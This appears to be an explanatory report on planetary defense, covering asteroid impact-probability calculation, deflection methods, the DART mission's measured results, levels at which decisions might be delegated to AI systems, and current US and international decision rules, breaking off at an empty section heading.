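# Could advanced AI be trusted with planetary defense decisions?

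## What is decided when an asteroid threatens Earth?

Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that may hit Earth and, when one is on its way, preventing the impact or limiting the harm. Astronomers find these objects with telescopes and orbit-calculating software. Space agencies would try to prevent an impact, most likely by sending a spacecraft to change the object's speed, and governments would have to authorise the mission. Nobody has yet had to deflect a real threat. Software already does much of the routine calculation, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become capable enough that people can reasonably ask how much of the remaining work it could take over. The answer depends on the decision, because an asteroid threat calls for several, and mistakes in some would do much more harm than mistakes in others.

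### Near-Earth objects

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. The European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Newsletter December 2026* counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets. Of these, 2,221 have some chance of hitting Earth, usually a minute one. Astronomers have found about 95% of NEOs wider than a kilometre, according to the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a ten-year plan for American planetary science. NASA's *Read-Ahead Information*, a briefing for officials in a 2024 asteroid exercise, estimates that there are about 25,000 NEOs of 140 metres or more, of which only 43% had been found.

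The figures below come from *Reference Sheet*, a handout for the same exercise.

| Diameter | Damage | Impact energy (megatons of TNT) | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Major explosion in the air | 1 | 100 years |
| 50 m | Local devastation | 10 | 1,000 years |
| 140 m | Regional devastation | 300 | 20,000 years |
| 300 m | Continental devastation | 2,000 | 70,000 years |
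| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 100,000 | 700,000 years |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million | 100 million years |

These are round numbers, and some are disputed. The National Academies give "more than 60 megatons" for a 140-metre object, far below 300. The energy depends on mass and speed, which diameter alone does not determine. The intervals between impacts are also uncertain. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million NEOs over 150 years, and three hit Earth. From this they estimated a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000 that an object of 140 metres or more will hit Earth, or one impact in 11,000 years. Two simulated hits would have given 6 in 100,000 and four would have given 12. Two other recent estimates were 4 in 100,000.

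Impacts at the small end of the table have occurred within living memory. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across, which no telescope had detected beforehand, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,600 people. No institution has experience with impacts of the sizes that would justify a deflection.

### From moving dots to a probability

A telescope records an asteroid as a moving dot, which gives a direction at a certain time and no distance. To get an orbit, software starts from a guess, computes where the asteroid should have appeared at each observation, and measures the gaps between prediction and record, the residuals. It then adjusts the orbit until it has minimised

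Q = Σ (eᵢ / σᵢ)²,

where eᵢ is the residual of observation i and σᵢ its expected error, so that precise observations count for more. This is a least-squares fit, as Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, describe it for Sentry-II, an impact-monitoring system built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

More than one orbit always fits the measurements of an asteroid. In *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026), the ESA mathematician Marco Fenucci calls these a "cloud of possible orbits". Sentry-II draws 10,000 "virtual asteroids" from this cloud, choosing more likely orbits more often, and simulates each one's path for a century. In the simplest method, the impact probability is the share of virtual asteroids that hit Earth. This method works badly for small probabilities,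 because 10,000 draws will usually include no impact with a one-in-a-million chance. Sentry-II therefore treats a hypothetical impact as an additional observation and refits the orbit. If an orbit fits both the real data and that impact, the software samples densely around it. Roa and colleagues estimate that this catches 99% of possible impacts whose probability is 3 in 10 million.

An impact probability is the chance, given the observations so far, that an object will hit Earth on a stated date. It measures what astronomers know, since the asteroid itself will either hit or miss. As the planetary scientist Richard Binzel put it in Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*, "Any number in between is just the space of your uncertainty."

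This is why the estimated probability of impact often rises before it drops sharply. Suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so it covers 1.3% of that line. If more observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth still lies on it, the probability rises to 3.2%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If further observations then shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to zero.

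Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in the last days of 2024, followed this course. ESA put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at 1.2% on 29 January 2025 and 1.8% on 6 February. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) reports that NASA's figure reached a record 3.1% before new data halved it overnight. By 25 February the estimated chance had fallen to 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises and falls* (2025).

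An asteroid that is going to hit Earth shows the same early rise in impact probability. In the 2024 exercise, the probability for an invented asteroid went from 0.01% to 2.7%, passed 10% within a few weeks, and stood at 72% when the asteroid moved too close to the Sun to observe. It would stay out of sight for seven months, so officials had to discuss what to do without being able to refine the estimate.

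Where the asteroid would hit is also uncertain. Observers usually know an asteroid's orbit better than its position along that orbit, so the possible impact points form a long, thin band across Earth's surface called the risk corridor. In the exercise, the corridor ran from the South Pacific across North America, the Atlantic and the Iberian Peninsula to Egypt and the coast of Saudi Arabia. More data would shorten the corridor.

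### Ways to move an asteroid

Deflection means making the asteroid reach the crossing point early or late, when Earth is elsewhere. A tiny change in speed is enough if its effect has years to build up. A change of one centimetre per second adds up to about 3,000 kilometres in ten years. The shift along the orbit is roughly three times that, because changing the asteroid's speed also changes how long each lap around the Sun takes. Earth's radius, for comparison, is about 6,400 kilometres. A push too weak to make the asteroid miss can shift the point of impact along the corridor, from one country to another.

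A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that pushes the asteroid by crashing into it, and debris flying off the surface adds to the push. NASA's DART mission demonstrated the method in 2022. The method does little against very large objects, needs several years' lead time, and may accidentally break up a small or loosely bound asteroid.

In ion beam deflection, a spacecraft stays beside the asteroid and pushes it with the exhaust of its ion engine for months or years. The push is gentle and controllers can steer it, but NASA estimates that the method would need a decade or more of warning, and nobody has tried it.

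A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers near an asteroid and uses the slight gravitational attraction between them to pull it off course. This method is even slower than an ion beam, is also untried, and is hard to manage around an irregular or tumbling asteroid.

A nuclear explosive device detonated at a distance from an asteroid heats the surface with radiation until a layer vaporises and pushes the asteroid in the opposite direction. A closer detonation or a larger yield can shatter the asteroid. A nuclear device gives by far the strongest push and may be the only option when the asteroid is large or the warning is short, but international law restricts its use.

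Which of these would work depends on the asteroid's mass and composition, and at first astronomers know neither. The invented asteroid was somewhere between 60 and 800 metres wide, so even if its density were known, its mass could vary by a factor of more than two thousand. A reconnaissance mission would narrow this range. According to the exercise's *Reference Sheet*, a high-speed flyby leaves the mass uncertain by about 50%, while a spacecraft that stays alongside the asteroid can determine it to within 1%. The speed change from a given impact is inversely proportional to the asteroid's mass, so if the asteroid is 50% heavier than planned for, the impactor changes its speed by a third less than intended.

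### The chain of decisions

The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) describes the American plan for such an emergency, from the first notification through reconnaissance to deflection and evacuation. The table divides that sequence into seven steps. The points of no return are inferences from physics and building times and do not appear in the protocols.

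| Step | What someone has to settle | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Whether to alert governments and the public | Never entirely: new data can correct a warning, though not undo the alarm |
| Observe more | Which telescopes to use, and when | When the asteroid fades from view |
| Send reconnaissance | Whether to measure the asteroid up close first | At the last launch date that leaves time to use the results |
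| Choose a method and direction | How to push, and which way | When no time remains to build a different spacecraft |
| Launch | Whether to send the deflection mission | At lift-off for the launch window; controllers may still steer the spacecraft aside |
| Strike | Whether to hit, detonate or start pushing | At contact or detonation; gradually, for a slow push |
| Strike again or evacuate | Whether to try once more or move people | At contact, for a second strike; evacuees can go home |

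Waiting can also rule out options permanently. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that even a well-defined spacecraft needs at least three years before it is ready for launch, and that one built to stay beside an asteroid typically takes five. In the exercise, the impact was fourteen years away. If work started immediately on a reconnaissance spacecraft that would stay beside the asteroid, it would launch in 2029. That would leave nine years for it to reach the asteroid and take measurements, for the deflection spacecraft to make its own journey, and for the push to gradually shift the asteroid's path far enough. To save time, engineers might have to start work on the deflection spacecraft before the measurements arrived, which would mean guessing which deflection method to use.

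Waiting for more observations can also help. When 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Astronomers observed it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), eight new measurements of its position cut the uncertainty in one coordinate of the 2032 flyby from 23,000 kilometres to 720, and ruled out the Moon impact and any Earth impact for the next hundred years.

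A one-shot decision is rare, irreversible and impossible to test in advance under real conditions. Most decisions in the chain lack at least one of these properties. Warning teams can correct their mistakes, and they get practice. ESA's Meerkat software, which watches for small objects about to hit Earth, identifies one a few times a year, typically two to twelve hours before impact. Torbet quotes the head of ESA's planetary defence office calling this "high-speed training". Space agencies have already sent reconnaissance craft to near-Earth asteroids such as Bennu and Ryugu, and emergency services already evacuate people from hurricanes. A launch is irreversible, but rockets fly often, and an impactor spacecraft does not affect the asteroid until it hits.

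That leaves the choice of method and direction, once there is no longer time for the alternatives, and the strike itself, whether first or second. The strike stays on the list even though NASA has carried one out with DART, because success with one asteroid is limited evidence about the next. Near-Earth objects range from heaps of rubble to fractured solid rock, and about 15% are pairs. A trial on the threatening asteroid itself would already be a deflection.

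Slow deflection methods are a partial exception. Controllers of an ion beam can measure the asteroid's path after a month of pushing and then stop or correct course, so they make a series of small decisions instead of one large one. An ion beam needs more warning time than an impactor, though, and fails against large objects. The choice between the two therefore also affects how much controllers can correct after the deflection begins.

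### Handing over a step

Four levels are enough to describe how much of a decision people delegate to a machine. At the first, calculating, the machine turns data into figures, such as an impact probability, and people judge what to do about them. At the second, recommending, it compares the options and proposes one, which a person has to accept or refuse. At the third, deciding, it makes a choice that takes effect without anyone's approval. At the fourth, carrying out, it performs an act, whether a person or the machine chose it. A gravity tractor, for example, has to hold its distance from the asteroid without waiting for instructions from Earth, but it does not choose whether or in which direction to pull.

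"AI" also covers at least three kinds of system that matter here. Fixed automated software follows rules that people wrote. Sentry-II and Meerkat are examples, as is Aegis, ESA's program for computing orbits and impact risks. Experts can read the rules, and another group can check the result with its own program. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to do a narrow task, such as telling a real asteroid from a flaw in an image. No one wrote its rules, but its makers can count its errors on thousands of new cases.

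The newest kind is a general model working as an agent. It is a large model trained on very broad material. People give it a goal and tools, and it works out its own steps. It might run an orbit program, read the mission studies, compare the options and draft a launch plan. It is the only one of the three kinds with enough range that it could plausibly handle the whole choice of method and direction. That range also makes it hard to check, because there is no fixed list of inputs to test it on.

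Whether advanced AI could be trusted with planetary defense therefore depends on which steps of the chain it would handle, at which delegation level, and what kind of system it is. Astronomers rely every day on fixed software that calculates impact probabilities, but the evidence for trusting that software gives us very little reason to trust an agent that decides, without anyone's approval, which way to push an asteroid.

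## What did the DART test show?

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first experiment in deflecting an asteroid. The agency launched the spacecraft, which was about the size of a small car, in November 2021. On 26 September 2022, some 11 million kilometres from Earth, it crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6.1 kilometres per second, with a mass at impact of about 580 kilograms. Dimorphos is about 151 metres across, large enough to devastate a region if it hit Earth, and orbits Didymos, an asteroid 730 metres across. Neither asteroid was a threat to Earth. Rivkin and Cheng (2023), two of the mission's scientists, describe its purpose as exploring whether the technology was ready in *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*.

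### Why NASA chose a double asteroid

A push on a lone asteroid is hard to measure because the asteroid travels around the Sun at tens of kilometres per second, and an impact changes that speed by perhaps a few millimetres per second. The difference takes years to show. Dimorphos orbits Didymos at only about 17 centimetres per second, completing each orbit in just under twelve hours. A change of a few millimetres per second alters the orbital period by minutes, which telescopes on Earth can measure. NASA could therefore run the experiment with a single spacecraft.

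From Earth the two asteroids look like one point of light, which dims slightly whenever one moves into the other's shadow. In *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) used these eclipses and radar to time the orbit. Astronomers had first recorded the eclipses in 2003, and before the impact they knew to within half a second that each orbit took 11.92 hours. They probably wouldn't have such a good record of an asteroid heading for Earth.

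DART's onboard software steered it to within 25 metres of the centre of its target, Dimorphos. The spacecraft hit the moon head-on and slowed it down. A moon that loses speed drops into a tighter orbit with a shorter period, so a drop in the orbital period would show that the test had worked.

### Thirty-three minutes

NASA had set the threshold for success at a reduction of 73 seconds, according to *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026). About twelve hours after the impact, the first radar estimate put the reduction at 36 minutes, give or take 15. Two weeks of observations narrowed the estimate to 33 minutes, give or take one, and two independent methods of analysis agreed.

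That is 27 times the threshold, but the threshold was low. Thomas and colleagues note that the period would have changed by about 7 minutes even if Dimorphos had absorbed the spacecraft and no debris had flown off. The pre-impact predictions are a harder standard. *Light curves and colours of the ejecta from Dimorphos* gives them as roughly 8.8 to 17 minutes for standard cases, while the most extreme simulations allowed for more than 40. The actual change was about twice the top of the standard range, though modellers had not ruled it out.

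Debris from the impact gave Dimorphos an extra push, because the asteroid recoiled as rock flew off in the opposite direction. A small Italian satellite, LICIACube, flew past less than three minutes after the impact and photographed the debris cloud. According to *The Dimorphos ejecta plume properties revealed by LICIACube*, the cloud was a cone 140 degrees wide, full of dust and boulders moving at speeds from a few tens of metres per second to about 500. The debris was far slower than the spacecraft had been, but it had more than ten thousand times the spacecraft's mass, or at least 0.3 to 0.5% of the mass of Dimorphos.

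### Beta, and the missing mass

The momentum enhancement factor, or beta (β), measures how much the debris helped. It is the momentum an asteroid gains from an impact, divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, define it through the equation

MΔv = mU + m(β − 1)(Ê·U)Ê.

Here M is the asteroid's mass and Δv its change in velocity, m and U are the spacecraft's mass and velocity, and Ê is the direction of the debris's overall momentum. The first term on the right is what the spacecraft delivered, and the second is the recoil. If all the motion lies along one line, the equation reduces to

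β = MΔv / mU.

A β of 1 means that the debris added nothing. At 2, it added as much momentum as the spacecraft did.

Cheng and colleagues worked out that a 33-minute change in the orbit meant a speed change of 2.70 millimetres per second, with an uncertainty of 0.10. They also knew the spacecraft's mass and speed almost exactly. They did not know M, because nobody had weighed Dimorphos. They therefore tried every density between 1,500 and 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre, and found that β was about 2.2 at the low end and 4.9 at the high end. Their best-known figure, 3.61, assumes a density of 2,400, which is correct only if Dimorphos and Didymos are equally dense. The relation is almost a straight line:

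β ≈ 3.61 × (density / 2,400) − 0.03.

Even after the experiment, with the asteroid's motion measured to within 4%, the estimate of β varied by more than a factor of two.

Researchers needed a second measurement to separate β from Dimorphos's mass, and they got it from the two asteroids' path around the Sun. Gravity holds the asteroids together, so a push on Dimorphos also pushes the pair. Astronomers already had a good estimate of the pair's combined mass from the way the two orbit each other. Almost all of that mass belongs to Didymos, so uncertainty about Dimorphos's mass hardly affects the total.

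The expected change in the pair's orbit around the Sun was tiny. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, looked for it using stellar occultations, when an asteroid briefly blocks a star's light. Volunteers recorded 22 occultations between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers combined these with about 6,000 ordinary position measurements and found that the impact had slowed the pair by 11.7 micrometres per second, give or take 1.3. Each 770-day orbit is now about 0.15 seconds shorter.

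Makadia and colleagues used this to calculate a β of 2.0 ± 0.3. This figure and the 2023 figure of 3.61 measure different things, so the new one is not a correction. The new figure describes the pair's motion around the Sun, so it includes only debris that escaped from both asteroids. The 2023 figure also includes debris that left Dimorphos but then landed on Didymos or stayed in orbit, which pushed Dimorphos without pushing the pair as a whole.

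Makadia and colleagues converted one β to the other by assuming that 90 to 100% of the debris momentum that left Dimorphos also left the pair. This gave a β of 2.1 ± 0.3 for Dimorphos itself, a mass of 2.7 billion kilograms and a density of about 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre. The simple formula gives the same β. Dimorphos gained 2.7 billion kilograms times 2.70 millimetres per second, or about 7.3 million kilogram-metres per second. Dividing that by the spacecraft's momentum of about 3.5 million gives 2.1.

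For a Dimorphos density of 1,540 kg/m³, the straight-line relation in the 2023 analysis gives a β of 2.3, which is within the error of the new value. But the analysis assumed that Dimorphos and Didymos have the same density, and the new estimate for Didymos is much higher, at 2,600 kg/m³. Dimorphos seems to be a loose heap of rubble with a good deal of empty space inside.

The new density is still an indirect estimate because it depends on how much debris stayed in the system. When Makadia and colleagues let the share of debris that escaped range from 25 to 100%, their results changed by only about one standard error. If a spacecraft finds that Dimorphos is heavier than they estimated, more debris must have stayed in the system at first than they assumed.

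### From a speed change to a miss

Suppose a lone asteroid with Dimorphos's mass were heading for the middle of Earth, and a spacecraft like DART struck it ten years before it was due to arrive. Whether the asteroid would miss Earth depends on how far the change in its speed would shift its position over those ten years.

On a roughly circular orbit, changing the speed v by a small amount Δv changes the size of the orbit by a fraction 2Δv/v. The time for one lap grows with the size of the orbit to the power 3/2, so it changes by a fraction 3Δv/v. Dimorphos itself followed this rule. The impact took away about 1.6% of its orbital speed, and its lap became 4.6% shorter. Over a lead time t, the asteroid therefore gets ahead of or behind its old schedule by 3tΔv/v. Multiplying by its speed gives the distance:

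displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t.

Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so 2.7 millimetres per second adds up to about 2,600 kilometres. That is less than half of Earth's radius, so the asteroid would still hit.

The table shows the same calculation for other values of β, with the same spacecraft and asteroid mass. Before the test, simulations and laboratory experiments had put β between about 1 and 6.

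| β | Speed change | Displacement after 10 years | Lead time to shift the asteroid by one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 mm/s | 1,200 km | 51 years |
| 2.1 (Dimorphos) | 2.7 mm/s | 2,600 km | 25 years |
| 4 | 5.3 mm/s | 5,000 km | 13 years |
| 6 | 7.9 mm/s | 7,500 km | 8.5 years |

Across the range that experts considered possible before 2022, the same mission could have needed anywhere from less than a decade to half a century of warning. Size matters even more, because an asteroid twice as wide and equally dense has eight times the mass. With the same β, a DART-sized impact would shift it by only about 320 kilometres in ten years.

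These figures are rough. A push has more effect when an asteroid on an elongated orbit is close to the Sun and moving fast, as Didymos and Dimorphos were in September 2022. For the pair as a whole, the formula predicts a displacement of 11 kilometres in ten years, while the measured change of 0.15 seconds per orbit around the Sun adds up to about 16 kilometres. Earth's gravity also draws in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss, so a real mission would need to move the asteroid by more than the distance to Earth's edge.

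A displacement of 2,600 kilometres, about the distance from London to Moscow, is large enough that the direction of a push matters a great deal even when the push falls short. If the asteroid would strike 2,000 kilometres inside Earth's edge, a shift of 2,600 kilometres towards that edge could make it narrowly miss. The same shift in the opposite direction would move the impact point further across the planet. Planners who counted on a β of 4 and got 2 could choose the right direction and still move the impact to people who had not been in danger before.

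### What Hera found

For four years, nobody knew what DART had done to Dimorphos itself. Astronomers could time its orbit with telescopes on Earth but could not see its surface, and the debris cloud had hidden the impact site from LICIACube. ESA launched the Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to inspect the damage and released Hera's first close-up images in November 2026.

ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes a crater that spans the width of Dimorphos and has flattened the face that DART struck. Elsewhere, the boulder fields look the same as in DART's pictures. Scientists had argued over whether they would find a crater, a changed shape or no visible change, and Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said the answer was "all three at once".

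Computer models had not settled the argument beforehand. Some 2024 simulations that matched the debris cloud and the new orbit produced a depression so broad that it reshaped the asteroid and left no distinct crater. GeekRadar's *Hera finds a crater as wide as one face of Dimorphos* (2026) notes that models now have to account for both the flattened face and the undisturbed boulders beyond it. This is a much stricter test than matching a change in the orbit.

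Dimorphos is also tumbling. Before the impact, astronomers believed that it always kept the same side towards Didymos, as the Moon does towards Earth. *DART Mission Determination of Momentum Transfer* (2020) had predicted that the impact would make it rock by up to about 10 degrees. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) reports that Didymos, which the spacecraft did not touch, now rotates at a slightly different rate.

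The other surprise was that hundreds of boulders, most a few metres in size, orbit the two asteroids. If the impact threw them up, they are part of the trapped debris that Makadia and colleagues had to make an assumption about. They are also a hazard to Hera, which has been circling at 25 to 30 kilometres. Its controllers have to track individual boulders before they bring it in to about 13 kilometres, which they plan to do in December. In January 2027 Hera is due to release two small satellites, one of which will study the interior of Dimorphos, according to Greenwood in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*.

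In a real emergency, a first strike might fall short and a second spacecraft might have to finish the deflection. The tumbling would hinder a gravity tractor, and any spacecraft that stays close would have to avoid the boulders. A lone asteroid would probably hold on to fewer boulders, since Didymos supplies most of the gravity in this system. Even so, the first attempt can make some kinds of second attempt harder, and no one had a reliable forecast of how Dimorphos would look after the impact.

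### What one test supports

Models were good enough to set limits on the outcome of the DART test, but not to predict a value within them. The broad forecasts held. β fell between 1 and 6. The impact did not endanger Earth, as *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) had said it could not, and Makadia and colleagues find that Earth is safe from the pair for at least the next hundred years. The narrower forecasts did worse. The standard figures for the orbit were too low by half or more, and both the working assumption about density and the 10-degree limit on rocking were wrong.

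In 2022, DART gave the first strong evidence that engineers can hit an asteroid 150 metres wide at 6 kilometres per second, and that an impact can move such an asteroid by a useful amount without shattering it, even if it is a pile of rubble. The engineers hit the asteroid at the first attempt.

The value of β is much harder to apply to another asteroid. Cheng and colleagues warn that different combinations of strength, porosity and internal friction can produce the same β, so a value near 2 is not enough to identify which properties of Dimorphos produced it. For planning other missions, Makadia and colleagues offer a β measured at right angles to the surface, which they estimate at 1.9 ± 0.3. They advise future users to widen that margin of error because DART struck between boulders, where the surface has no well-defined slope. Dimorphos is also a stony asteroid. For a metallic one, or one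 made of fractured solid rock, planners would have little evidence beyond simulations and laboratory impact experiments.

A cautious planner could assume a β of 1, counting on no extra push from debris. For an asteroid like Dimorphos, the planner would then need to bring about twice as much momentum as the measured β would require, either in one heavier spacecraft or in several. But DART's 580-kilogram spacecraft already left a crater as wide as the asteroid. A much heavier one might break such a body apart, and the pieces could still be on course for Earth. DART also tested only one combination of spacecraft and target, and it provides no direct evidence about ion beams, gravity tractors or nuclear devices.

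In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had a successful impact to study and an excellent measurement of the resulting speed change. They ran 100,000 simulated combinations of the remaining unknowns and still could not say whether β was nearer to 2 or to 5. More computing power or a better program would not have narrowed that range, because the missing quantity was the mass of Dimorphos, which the data did not yet contain. Before a real deflection, planners would know even less, since they would have no measured speed change. An AI system using the same observations would face the same gap. A reconnaissance mission could supply the asteroid's mass, but β would remain a forecast until the spacecraft hit.

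## Who decides today, and by what rules?

No person or institution has the authority to order an asteroid deflected on behalf of the world. Existing rules specify who must warn whom about a threat and when experts should start planning a mission, but they are much vaguer about who then chooses the mission. In practice, that choice falls to the few governments that can send a spacecraft to an asteroid.

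### From the monitoring centre to the White House

An American warning starts at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, which runs Sentry-II and reports worrying results to NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. An internal rule, NASA Policy Directive 8740.1, determines whom NASA must then notify. NASA sends a formal notification only after experts have checked the early estimates, and the public will probably know about the asteroid by then.

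According to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the NASA Administrator reports an impact threat first to the National Security Council, which advises the President. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is next, followed by the National Military Command Center, Strategic Command, Space Command and the State Department. The Department of Homeland Security follows if the impact could cause damage on US territory, and two regional military commands are last. NASA does not need White House approval before it alerts other agencies. The NSTC wanted the directive to make this explicit, because there might be only hours of warning before a small asteroid hits.

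The directive covers only warnings. For the response, the NSTC recommends that the National Security Advisor coordinate the government's work and that NASA plan and carry out any space mission, with help from the Departments of Defense and Energy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would lead the emergency response on the ground, and the State Department would deal with other countries. Experts would compare the possible missions and make recommendations to the President.

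The U.S. Code's *Near-Earth object survey and policy with respect to threats posed* required the director of the White House science office to adopt a notification policy and make one or more agencies responsible for protecting the country by September 2012. The provision does not specify who may order a deflection.

### From NASA to other governments

Two international groups involve other countries in the process. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, pools observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which ESA chairs, compares possible missions and recommends some of them. Both groups date from 2013. The United Nations has endorsed them, but SMPAG is a voluntary association of space agencies, not a UN body.

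When a threat is serious enough, IAWN informs SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which notifies the UN's member states. SMPAG can then propose a plan to the governments that would have to pay for it. SMPAG cannot order, fund or launch a mission, and the UN office cannot choose one. According to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report*, member states decide whether to pursue what SMPAG recommends. In terms of delegation levels, IAWN calculates, SMPAG recommends, and national governments decide on missions and carry them out.

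Most governments that receive a warning could not act on it themselves. A country in the risk corridor that has no space programme would have to persuade another government to launch a mission, and would have no formal vote on which way to push the object.

### The thresholds for action

The two groups share a set of thresholds, which SMPAG adopted in 2017. The conditions below come from SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*. An asteroid triggers an action only if it meets every condition in that action's row.

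| Action | Impact probability | Diameter | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Preparedness planning begins on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | Above 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

The 1% level is a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. SMPAG also thought that individuals and governments could understand the figure. Most objects wider than 10 metres could have some effect on the ground, even if only a blast of air or falling fragments. Preparedness planning starts at a higher probability because officials need a usable risk corridor to know which places to prepare. SMPAG chose the low limit of 20 metres after the damage at Chelyabinsk, which it estimated was caused by an object of about 18 metres. Mission planning can start up to 50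 years ahead because an early reconnaissance mission makes a later deflection more effective.

Under current rules, even a 30% chance of a 40-metre asteroid hitting Earth in 15 years would require only a warning and preparations on the ground, not mission planning.

Astronomers often know only how bright an asteroid is. Each size limit therefore has a rough equivalent in absolute magnitude, which measures brightness at a standard distance and is lower for brighter objects. The equivalents are 28 for 10 metres, 27 for 20 metres and 26 for 50 metres. Converting magnitude to size requires an assumption about how much sunlight the surface reflects. The standard formula for the diameter in kilometres is

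D = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5),

where H is the absolute magnitude and p is the reflectivity. With a typical reflectivity of 0.14, a magnitude of 26 corresponds to about 22 metres, not 50. An asteroid that astronomers know only from its brightness can therefore trigger mission planning at less than half the stated size.

A bigger weakness is that the required probability does not fall as the possible damage rises. A kilometre-wide asteroid with a 0.9% chance of impact would meet none of the three thresholds, even though it could cause a global catastrophe, while a 12-metre rock with a 1.1% chance would require a formal warning. Experts would surely not ignore the larger object, and nothing forbids them from acting early, but they would be relying on their own judgement. Software that followed the thresholds literally would not respond to it.

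### When the United States would consider a mission

American officials added their own benchmarks in January 2021. The NSTC recommends that the United States consider a reconnaissance mission whenever a threat meets SMPAG's conditions for mission planning and there is enough time to fly one, probably more than three years. The threshold is deliberately low because such a mission would resemble the scientific missions that countries already fly and would produce useful science even if the asteroid turned out to be harmless.

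The bar for preventing an impact, by deflecting the asteroid or breaking it up, is higher.

| Type of test | Conditions | How many must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Impact within 50 years; impact probability above 10% | Both |
| Feasibility | Prevention is technically feasible; the mission is substantially more likely to lower the probability of impact than to raise it; waiting for a better prediction would substantially reduce the chance of success | All three |
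| Hazard | An impact would probably kill many people in the United States, on the order of 100 or more; or it would probably cost the US economy more than the mission | At least one |

The hazard tests concern what would happen if the asteroid hit. Deaths count only if evacuation could not prevent them, and with years of warning people could leave most small danger zones. For smaller asteroids, the decision would therefore often depend on the economic test. The NSTC estimated that a prevention mission would cost roughly $400 million to $800 million and that the damage at Chelyabinsk was about $33 million, so a repeat of Chelyabinsk would not qualify for a mission. It expected an asteroid to meet the tests if it was at least 50 metres across and heading for a populated part of the United States, 140 metres and heading for North America, or 300 metres and heading for anywhere in the world.

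The NSTC set no benchmark for a threat that would do this much damage only in other countries. It recommended that the United States consult its international partners before deciding on a mission. It did not address political, social or legal questions, but acknowledged that a decision would not rest solely on technical feasibility and a simple comparison of costs.

The second feasibility test considers only the overall probability of an impact on Earth, so a push that lowered this probability would pass even if it moved the remaining risk to another country. No other benchmark covers the people this would put in greater danger.

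The 2021 American protocols are still current. NSTC's *National Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan for Near Earth Object Hazards* (2023) updated a 2018 strategy, and NASA issued its own strategy the same month. Both aim for closer international cooperation and regular exercises, but neither replaced the protocols. In August 2026, NASA's *National Policy and Planning*, the agency's list of relevant policies, still included all three documents and no successor to any of them.

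### The exercise of April 2024

NASA and FEMA tested these arrangements on 2 and 3 April 2024, using the hypothetical asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting Earth in about 14 years. About 95 people took part, most of them in person at a laboratory in Maryland. They came from US agencies, the White House, the UN, ESA, the UK Space Agency, IAWN and SMPAG, among others. The simulated impacts would affect about 270,000 people on average, with a range from zero to 20 million. The threat had already crossed SMPAG's threshold for planning missions and the US benchmarks for considering prevention.

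By the end of the first day, participants had worked out three options for senior officials:

- wait seven months until telescopes could see the asteroid again;
- immediately start building a flyby spacecraft, for about $200 million to $400 million, and aim to launch it in November 2025;
- start building a spacecraft that would stay beside the asteroid, for $800 million to $1 billion, with the possibility of adding equipment to deflect it for another $200 million to $300 million.

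Senior officials discussed these options the next morning until the organisers stopped them to keep to the timetable. Many participants wanted more information about the asteroid as soon as possible, but doubted anyone would pay for it until the risk was more definite.

NASA concluded that the process for deciding on space missions "remains unclear" and that neither the United States nor international bodies had discussed it adequately. Officials had not set down clear criteria for a mission or how much risk they would accept, and they had paid too little attention to the deadlines for approving each option. Some participants did not fully understand SMPAG's role. Disaster preparedness had no international body comparable to IAWN or SMPAG.

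Participants could use the existing benchmarks to determine that a mission was worth considering, but not which mission to choose or who would choose if governments disagreed. This would be a problem for any plan to give the decision to an AI system, because someone must have the authority to decide before they can delegate it. The system would also need criteria, and the officials who would have to supply them had not yet agreed on any.

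### 2024 YR4 and the thresholds

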